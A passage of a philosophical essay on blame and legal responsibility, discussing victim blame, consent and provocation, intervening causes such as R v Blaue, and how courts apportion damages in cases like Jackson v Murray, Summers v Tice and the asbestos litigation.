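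The measure of blame is also limited because participants had to divide 100% between the victim, the perpetrator and the circumstances, which assumes that the total amount of blame is fixed. Someone who thought that Dan was entirely to blame and that Lisa had been a little careless could not say both. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019) raises a different worry, that people may hide their blame of victims because they know that others disapprove of it.

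Niemi and Young found that ratings of the victim's responsibility statistically accounted for the effects of values and wording on blame, but blame ratings did not account for the effects on responsibility. They suggest that people first judge the victim to be responsible, in a largely non-moral sense, and then blame her. This order would be the reverse of the one in Alicke's explanation of the cocaine case. But participants rated how "responsible" the victim was, and if Sytsma is right about ordinary causal language, those ratings may already have partly expressed blame.

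### Consent, attack and provocation

A victim's conduct sometimes makes the other person's act less wrong. If the woman on the sofa had told the man to take her wallet, he would not have been stealing it. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". Leaving a door unlocked doesn't give anyone permission to come in, though it may make coming in easier.

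An attacker can also change what others may do to him. Ortiz de Urbina Gimeno (2008), in *Old Wine in New Wineskins?*, imagines a man who walks towards you with a knife and stops fourteen feet away. You may point a gun at him now, but shoot only if he keeps coming. If he drops the knife and walks away, you soon may no longer do either. You can defend yourself without wronging him because he is threatening you, not because he was careless about his own safety.

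In *Conditional Rights and Comparative Wrongs* (2005), the criminal law professor Vera Bergelson argues that people's rights depend on what they do. People can voluntarily reduce their right not to be harmed, by consenting or accepting a risk, or involuntarily reduce it, by attacking someone else's legal rights. She argues that the offender should then have a complete or partial defence, because harming the victim was either no wrong or a lesser one.

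Bergelson's principle doesn't reduce the burglar's blame, because leaving a door unlocked doesn't attack his rights. She doesn't intend it to reduce a rapist's blame either. In the ABA Journal's *Law Prof*, she says that a woman obviously doesn't lose or reduce her right not to be harmed by wearing a low-cut dress, having a drink with a man or kissing him. The idea of accepting a risk also needs care, because a woman who walks home through a dangerous area knows that someone may rob her but doesn't agree to be robbed.

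Harel (1993), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law*, argues that courts should also consider victims' carelessness when they sentence offenders, because ignoring it gives potential victims less incentive to take precautions. But if the risk of theft doesn't make people lock their doors, the prospect of a shorter sentence for the burglar probably won't either. Even if Harel is right about incentives, his argument supports reducing the burglar's punishment but doesn't show that he is less to blame.

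Ortiz de Urbina Gimeno accepts that victims' conduct often matters, but thinks that Bergelson's principle that rights depend on conduct groups together very different things. The law lets people decide whether to consent and respects either choice, but it doesn't give anyone a choice about whether to attack others. He also finds it strange to call people victims under criminal law when they have consented, or when someone has injured them in justified self-defence. He thinks the principle is too empty to settle practical problems because it doesn't specify which conduct reduces which rights.

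The disagreement matters most in cases of provocation. Suppose A spits in B's face and walks slowly towards the door, and B punches him. B can't claim self-defence, because A is no longer a threat. Bergelson thinks the punch is partly justified because A has violated B's rights. Ortiz de Urbina Gimeno thinks the punch is just as forbidden as any other, but that B has a partial excuse because it is hard to control oneself after such an insult.

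Bergelson asks why, if anger is the excuse, the law reduces B's liability when he hits A, who provoked him, but not when he hits a bystander. Ortiz de Urbina Gimeno replies that an excuse of this kind has to be understandable. We can understand why B wanted to hit A, but not why he would hit someone who had done nothing to him.

This reply is persuasive, and the excuse theory also explains why the law requires B to have lost his temper. If B calmly punches A because he thinks A deserves it, A has violated B's rights just as much, yet B doesn't seem entitled to the same leniency. Provocation seems to lower B's blame mainly by making it harder for him to do the right thing, much as Harris's childhood might have made it harder for Harris.

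Ortiz de Urbina Gimeno also accuses Bergelson of treating provocation as a "zero sum game", in which B's position has to improve if A's gets worse. He prefers the approach of Spanish law. Suppose A provokes B into attacking him, then kills B while fighting back. Because A provoked the attack, he has only a partial claim of self-defence, which might reduce his sentence for homicide from 10–15 years to 5–10, or even lower. But B's attack does not become partly justified just because A has lost part of his defence.

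### A bomb with a faulty fuse

A wrongdoer may also say that somebody else took over after he acted. Suppose A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, and the bomb kills V. Kaiserman compares this with a case in which the fuse fizzles out, but B, another enemy of V's, happens to walk past and relights it, and the bomb kills V. In both cases V would have lived if A had not planted the bomb, but A seems much less responsible for his death in the second.

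Hart and Honoré would explain this by saying that B's act breaks the causal chain. On their view, when someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation to cause harm, we do not trace the harm back to whoever created the situation.

Kaiserman then replaces B with a bolt of lightning that relights the fuse. A again seems less responsible than if his own fuse had set off the bomb, even though nobody else is responsible. So the reduction in A's responsibility can't be explained by B taking some of it, as the fixed-amount assumption would suggest.

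Zimmerman also thinks there is nothing special about intervening people. He suggests that they reduce responsibility because their actions are often hard to foresee and control. But V's death was exactly what A expected. A didn't foresee how the bomb would go off, but people don't need to know how their weapons work. Kaiserman points out that someone who kills with a gun is no less responsible if, unknown to him, it fires bullets by electricity.

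Kaiserman's own explanation is that lighting the fuse was enough to kill V in the original case, but not in the other two, where the fuse went out. In those cases, A's act only contributed to the death, along with B's act or the lightning, so A is partly responsible, as he is in *Two Assassins (Hardy Victim)*.

The lightning case is consistent with Hart and Honoré's view, since they also think that an extraordinary coincidence can break a causal chain. But they need two rules where Kaiserman needs one, and their view goes too far if it implies that A did not cause V's death at all, because A's bomb killed V, as A intended.

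The idea that free choices break the chain faces a bigger problem if we change the story slightly. Suppose the fuse burns normally. B walks past, realises that he could stamp it out, and leaves it burning because he wants V dead. His choice is as free and deliberate as before, but A doesn't seem any less responsible for the death. Kaiserman can say that lighting the fuse was enough this time. Hart and Honoré could reply that B merely let the chain continue, but then A's responsibility depends on how B's choice affected the process A started, as well as on whether it was free.

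A later wrongdoer's free choice does not always remove the first person's blame. If a woman breaks her promise to lock up and a burglar gets in, her housemate can still blame her, even though the burglar acted freely, because the point of the promise was to keep burglars out. Someone who hires a killer is also to blame for the death, although the killer freely chooses to kill. Hart and Honoré allow for this by holding that a person can be responsible for harm because they gave someone else an opportunity or a reason to do it, which they treat as separate from causing the harm.

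In every version, A lit the fuse to kill V, so Talbert, Demirtas and Zimmerman would all say that he deserves the same amount of blame for the bomb.

### The woman who refused a transfusion

Sometimes the later choice is the victim's own, as in the Court of Appeal case *R v Blaue* (1975). Robert Blaue went into the house of Jacolyn Woodhead, aged eighteen, and asked her for sex. When she refused, he stabbed her, causing four serious wounds, one of which pierced her lung. At the hospital, a surgeon decided that she needed a blood transfusion and then an operation. She was a Jehovah's Witness and refused the transfusion. Staff told her she would die without it, and she confirmed her refusal in writing. She died at 12.45 the next morning.

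The prosecution admitted that a transfusion would have saved the victim and that her refusal was a cause of her death. Its evidence showed that she was conscious throughout, refused deliberately and knew what would happen. Blaue's lawyer argued that her decision had broken the causal chain between the stabbing and the death. The trial judge left the question to the jury, but said they had very little option except to find that the stab wound was still an operative or substantial cause. They convicted Blaue of manslaughter rather than murder because of his diminished responsibility, not because of anything she did.

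The appeal failed. LawTeacher's *R v Blaue* (2021) connects the case with the "egg shell skull" rule, under which a person who injures someone unusually fragile can't use that fragility as a defence. The court applied the same principle to Woodhead's beliefs.

This is an awkward result for Hart and Honoré's view, because her refusal seems to have been free, deliberate and fully informed. They could say that it wasn't free in the relevant sense, since Blaue had forced her to choose between her life and her faith. They could also say that she wasn't trying to bring about her death, and that she didn't start the bleeding but only let it continue.

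On Kaiserman's account, when a stabbing victim dies after refusing a blood transfusion, we have to ask whether the stabbing was enough to kill her in the circumstances. It was enough if we hold fixed that she would refuse blood, but not if we hold fixed only that the hospital could have given her a transfusion. Kaiserman thinks we decide such cases by asking whether the victim's response was normal or proper. For example, we hold a reckless driver fully responsible when a passenger jumps from the car in fear of his life and breaks a leg, provided the passenger had no reasonable alternative.

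People will disagree about whether Woodhead had a reasonable alternative, and as with the speeding motorist, we need a moral view to settle the matter. Those who think a believer can't reasonably give up her faith to undo the effects of a stabbing will hold Blaue fully responsible for Woodhead's death. Others will say she should have accepted the blood, and hold him only partly responsible. Under the court's rule, a jury doesn't have to decide which religious beliefs are reasonable, but Blaue is liable for the death even if he is only partly responsible on Kaiserman's account.

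It is much clearer that her refusal doesn't make the stabbing any less wrong. She had no duty to anyone, least of all to Blaue, to accept treatment that would reduce the charge against him. She also made her decision hours after the attack, so it could not have affected his self-control or intentions. *R v Jitesh Master* (2007), summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, was a later case about a victim's existing medical condition. The Court of Appeal held that the condition could not reduce the offender's moral culpability, and that judges should concentrate on the crime and his intent.

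On Tiffany's view, the blame Blaue deserves could still depend on how responsible he was for Woodhead's death. But the jury also convicted him of wounding her with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, a charge that did not depend on her death, and the judge gave him a life sentence for that as well as for the manslaughter.

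## How do courts divide liability among several causes?

A criminal court can convict two people of the same killing and punish each in full. A civil court awarding compensation can't treat them as independently, because the loss has a fixed size. Suppose V's family loses £100,000 of income when the two assassins kill him. A and B may both be fully responsible for his death, as Zimmerman and Kaiserman think, but the family can't collect £200,000. Someone has to decide how much each assassin pays, even if there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

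### When one wrongdoer can't pay

Suppose a van and a lorry collide and knock over a cyclist, whose losses come to £100,000. The court finds the van driver 50% at fault, the lorry driver 30%, and the cyclist 20% because she had no lights. The lorry driver is insolvent and has no insurance.

The cyclist bears £20,000 herself because of her own carelessness. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the other £80,000 from either driver. If the van driver pays it all, he can claim £30,000 back from the lorry driver (a "contribution"), but here he will get nothing. Under several liability, each driver owes only his own share, so the cyclist goes without the lorry driver's £30,000.

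| | Joint and several liability | Several liability only |
|---|---|---|
| Van driver pays | £80,000 | £50,000 |
| Lorry driver pays | £0 | £0 |
| Cyclist bears | £20,000 | £50,000 |

If the lorry driver could pay, both rules would lead to the same result in the end. The choice between them mainly determines who bears the loss when a wrongdoer is bankrupt or has disappeared. A compromise would split the missing £30,000 between the van driver and the cyclist in proportion to their fault, five to two. The van driver would then pay about £71,400 in total, and the cyclist would bear about £28,600.

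Joint and several liability applies only when the wrongdoers caused a single loss. In 1961 Lord Justice Devlin imagined four men who, acting separately, hit someone one after another. The victim is hospitalised with shock and loses a month's wages. Each attacker is liable for all the lost wages, but if one of them also broke the victim's finger, only he is liable for that injury. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), an asbestos case in the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann quoted Devlin's account of the rule.

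### What the percentages measure

The UK's *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945* provides that a claimant's own fault reduces her damages rather than defeating her claim. The court reduces them by the amount it thinks "just and equitable" given her share in the responsibility for the damage. The Act sets no method for working out this share. British judges consider both how blameworthy each party was and the "causative potency" of each party's conduct, meaning how much it contributed to the damage.

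A mining case from 1953 shows how the two factors work together. An employer told two miners to bring down a dangerous roof and not to work under it in the meantime. They tried and gave up, and one of them then worked under the roof, which collapsed and killed him. Both men were at fault for leaving the roof up, but the dead man was also at fault for going under it. The trial judge put his share of responsibility at 50%, and the House of Lords raised it to 80%.

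Other courts put more emphasis on fault. When California's Supreme Court introduced a similar system in 1975, it first wrote that people should pay in proportion to their "causal responsibility" and then changed this to "respective fault".

The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how hard it is to turn these factors into a number. On a January evening in 2004, a thirteen-year-old girl got off her school minibus on a country road in Scotland, stepped out from behind it and ran into the path of a car, which seriously injured her. The driver had seen the bus but kept going at about 50 miles an hour, when a reasonable speed would have been 30 to 40. He told the court that the risk of children running out was "not his fault". He could not have stopped once she appeared, but she would have crossed safely if he had slowed down earlier.

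Three courts divided the responsibility differently. The table shows what each decision would mean for a loss of £100,000.

| Court | The girl's share | Her damages |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 90% | £10,000 |
| Scottish appeal court | 70% | £30,000 |
| UK Supreme Court | 50% | £50,000 |

Nobody had disputed the trial judge's findings about what happened. The judge thought the main cause of the accident was the girl's "reckless folly" in running out when the driver could no longer avoid her. The appeal judges thought she had been careless rather than reckless, and that a child would find it hard to judge a car's speed from its headlights at dusk. They also thought the driver's conduct had more causative potency than hers, because a car is potentially a dangerous weapon.

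Lord Reed, writing for a three-to-two majority in the UK Supreme Court, could not see how the appeal judges had arrived at a 70% share for the girl. If the driver had contributed more to the accident, she could bear the larger share only if she was much more to blame, and the judges' own reasons suggested she was not. He concluded that the driver was at least as blameworthy as the girl and had played at least an equal part in causing her injuries. Lord Hodge, dissenting, pointed out that the driver was well within the 60 mph limit and that the girl fully understood the danger.

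Lord Reed accepted that no apportionment can be "demonstrably correct". One reason is that nobody can measure blameworthiness or causative potency precisely. He thought a more basic reason was that the driver's fault and the girl's fault have no common scale. The driver broke a duty that he owed to the girl, whereas she failed to look after herself, so "fault" means something different in each case.

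Appeal judges therefore don't change a percentage just because they would have chosen a different one. They are more willing to intervene when they disagree about who was more responsible. In an earlier case, Lady Hale held that the difference between 60% and 40% was more significant than the difference between 40% and 20%, because only the first changes which party bears the larger share. These figures are therefore best treated as rough rankings. In the girl's case, judges disagreed even about the ranking. Of the nine who heard it, only the three in the final majority put her share as low as half.

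The percentages are also poor evidence that causal contributions come in degrees, which Sartorio denies. The appeal judges counted the danger of a speeding car towards causative potency, while Lord Reed preferred to count it towards blameworthiness. He thought this made no difference to the final figure, so we can't work out from the figure how much the judges thought each person caused.

### Which hunter fired the shot?

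The driver and the girl had both clearly helped to cause her injuries. In *Summers v. Tice*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a third man while shooting at a quail. A pellet hit him in the eye, and he could not prove whose gun it came from.

A claimant must normally show that the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If the two hunters were equally likely to have fired the pellet, each had only a 50% chance of having fired it. Both would therefore escape liability, although one of them had certainly injured the claimant. A better definition of causation, such as the NESS test, would not help, because nobody knew which gun had fired the pellet.

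The court told each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for all of it. This might make one hunter pay for the other's shot, but even the hunter who missed had carelessly fired towards the man.

This solution is harder to justify when there are hundreds of possible culprits. From the 1940s, pregnant women in America took a drug called DES, which injured some of their daughters years later. About 300 companies had sold it over 24 years, and few daughters could find out who had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed the daughters to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. The court later confirmed that each company was liable only for its own share.

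Suppose the drug injured 1,000 daughters, who each lost $100,000, and one company had 10% of the market. Its pills probably injured about 100 of them, causing losses of about $10 million. If the company pays each daughter $10,000, it also pays $10 million in total. It pays the wrong amount in every case, since it owed each daughter either $100,000 or nothing, but the total is about right. This defence of the rule depends on having many claimants and a reasonably accurate estimate of market share, so it would not apply to a case with two hunters and one injured man.

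### Asbestos

Mesothelioma is a cancer that asbestos dust can cause decades after a person breathes it in. In *Barker*, the trial judge compared exposure to playing roulette. More spins make your number more likely to come up, but when it does, a single spin probably produced it. Asbestosis is different because each exposure can make it worse, so a court can divide the harm between employers.

If two employers negligently exposed a worker to similar amounts of asbestos and he developed mesothelioma, he could not show that either one had probably caused it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords considered three such cases and held that a worker could sue any employer who had negligently added to his risk of the disease, without proving which exposure caused it.

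Lord Bingham admitted that an employer might have to pay for harm it had not caused, but he thought it would be much more unjust to leave the workers with nothing. He also pointed out that, under the ordinary rule, an employer could avoid liability for mesothelioma by hiring only people whom other employers had already exposed to too much asbestos.

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer had to pay. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers and later as a self-employed plasterer, when he failed to protect himself properly. One employer was insolvent, and the trial judge held the other, now called Corus, liable for the whole loss, less 20% for Barker's carelessness. In 2006 the House of Lords decided instead that each employer should pay only in proportion to how much it had added to the risk. The majority was four to one, according to the Law Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible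 injury case*.

Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the employers were liable for creating a risk, and that a risk can be divided even if a disease can't, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a bigger chance of winning than someone who buys one. He accepted that a person who has caused a harm should not pay less because someone else caused it too. But Corus was liable only because it might have caused the disease, so he thought it fairer to divide the damages according to the probabilities.

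This disadvantaged workers whose employers had gone out of business. In one of the other cases before the House of Lords, insolvent companies with insolvent insurers accounted for 83.22% of the time Mr Patterson was exposed. If risk were measured by time, the two remaining companies would together have owed less than 17% of the damages.

Parliament reversed this result within three months. Under section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, anyone liable for negligently exposing a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is liable for the whole loss, jointly and severally with any others. An employer who pays can claim contributions from the others, normally based on how long each exposed the victim, and a court can still reduce the damages if the victim was careless. The Department for Constitutional Affairs explained in its notes to the Act that the House of Lords' rule would have left victims to bear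 the risk of an employer's insolvency and to trace every employer they could, while they and their families were already suffering.

The Act covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who had worked for six employers and developed lung cancer from asbestos. Again, scientists could estimate how much each employer had added to his risk but not whose asbestos had caused the disease. The court applied *Fairchild* but made each employer liable only for its share. According to the At Work Partnership, an occupational health publisher, this meant the claimant could recover only part of the damages.

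Suppose two colleagues have identical careers, and only one of their negligent employers is still in business. If one colleague gets mesothelioma and the other gets lung cancer, the first can recover all her damages from that employer, while the second can recover only the employer's share. The employer treated them the same way, so this difference can't reflect how much it is to blame.

An employer also escapes liability if it added too little to the risk. Elaine Johnstone died of mesothelioma in 2019. In the 1980s she had worked in a garage's office, across a yard from a workshop where a mechanic used compressed air to blow asbestos dust out of brakes and clutches. The garage admitted that this was unsafe and breached its duty. The trial judge estimated that the garage had raised her risk of the disease by 0.1% or less, and held that this was too little to make it liable, according to the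 Court of Appeal's judgment in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025). The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, the Law Gazette reported. In October 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Weightmans, the law firm that defended the garage.

The combined result is that an employer who added slightly too little to the risk pays nothing, while one who added slightly more may have to pay for the whole disease.

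### Should people pay only for what they contributed?

In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) rejects this all-or-nothing approach and argues that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to it. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that this part of the law exists to make wrongdoers put right the losses they wrongfully cause.

In one of his examples, a drunk driver and a rainstorm together cause a crash. Suppose the drunk driving would have had a 0.9 chance of leading to the crash without the rain, and the rain would have had a 0.2 chance without the drunk driving. The driver's contribution is then

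0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and the rain's is about 0.18. (The original article had these results the wrong way round, which Kaiserman put right in *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017).) If the crash costs a pedestrian £100,000, the driver owes her about £82,000. She can't sue the rain, so she bears the other £18,000 herself, even if she did nothing wrong. This goes further than ordinary several liability, which would not normally give the weather a share.

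The pedestrian could object that she would have lost nothing if the driver had been sober. Compensation is usually meant to put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong, and for her that would take £100,000. The rain may help explain the crash, but drivers are supposed to allow for rain.

This is a strong objection, but the principle behind it gives a worse answer in *Two Assassins*. If A had not fired, B would still have killed V, so V's family would be just as badly off. If each assassin owes them only the difference that his wrong made, neither owes them anything. Supporters of full liability therefore need another reason to make A pay, such as the fact that he did kill V. Kaiserman can hold both assassins fully liable, because each bullet was enough to kill V.

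Kaiserman's proposal looks less attractive when it takes both bullets to kill V. If B has no money, V's family recovers only part of its loss from A, although V would have lived if A had not fired. Lord Hoffmann's principle, that causing a harm along with someone else is no reason to pay less, seems to require A to pay in full. Kaiserman answers that A's bullet was only part of the cause of V's death, whoever or whatever fired the other one.

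Another argument for full liability doesn't depend on how much A contributed. Someone has to bear B's share, and it seems fairer to put it on a murderer than on his victim's family. A supporter of partial liability could reply that A isn't responsible for B's lack of money, and that a public scheme could pay the family instead. Parliament created a scheme roughly like this in the *Mesothelioma Act 2014*, for people whose employers negligently exposed them to asbestos but who have no employer or insurer left to sue. But where there is no such scheme, either A or the family must bear the loss, and the case for making A pay is strong.

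Kaiserman's formula would also be difficult to apply to many ordinary accidents. In *Jackson v Murray*, the driver's speed would have been very unlikely to injure the girl if she had crossed with care, and her running out would have been very unlikely to lead to an injury if he had driven with care. The formula's answer would depend on the ratio between these two tiny probabilities, which nobody knows. If both were zero, it would give no answer. The judges' percentages were rough, but the judges could base them on what they knew about how careless each person had been.

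### Does a bigger bill mean more blame?

The van driver has to pay £30,000 more if the lorry driver is bankrupt, but he didn't drive any worse. The managers who exposed Mr Barker to asbestos in 1962 did not become more blameworthy when Parliament changed the law in 2006. Rules about who pays also depend on who can afford to, how much evidence has survived and how long a dying person should have to spend in court. These are good reasons for choosing a compensation rule, but they don't affect how much blame anyone deserves.

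Even when a court explicitly considers blameworthiness, the percentage of liability it assigns someone reflects how his blame compares with that of the others involved in the same case, not how blameworthy he is overall. Suppose one driver glances at his radio for a second and hits a pedestrian who is crossing carefully. Another driver races through a town at twice the speed limit and hits a pedestrian who steps out without looking. The first driver might be liable for 100% of the loss and the second for only 70%, although the second behaved much worse, because the pedestrian he hit was also careless.

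The reasons behind the percentages are more useful to a moral philosopher than the percentages themselves. The judges in *Jackson v Murray* thought hard about how much care people can expect from a thirteen-year-old and what a driver should do when he sees a stationary bus. Someone deciding how much to blame the driver could learn from these arguments without accepting that he was 50% responsible.

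Joint and several liability also shows that people can divide damages without treating responsibility as a fixed amount. Each of Devlin's four attackers is liable to the victim for all the lost wages, even though they may divide the cost among themselves. A wrongdoer who pays a quarter of the damages can't infer that he deserves only a quarter of the blame.

The law is less useful for settling the dispute over whether causing a harm makes someone more blameworthy. If new evidence had shown which hunter fired the pellet, only that hunter would have had to pay. Tiffany could take this to mean that the hunter who fired it had done something worse than the other, while Demirtas could say that he merely owed compensation for the injury.
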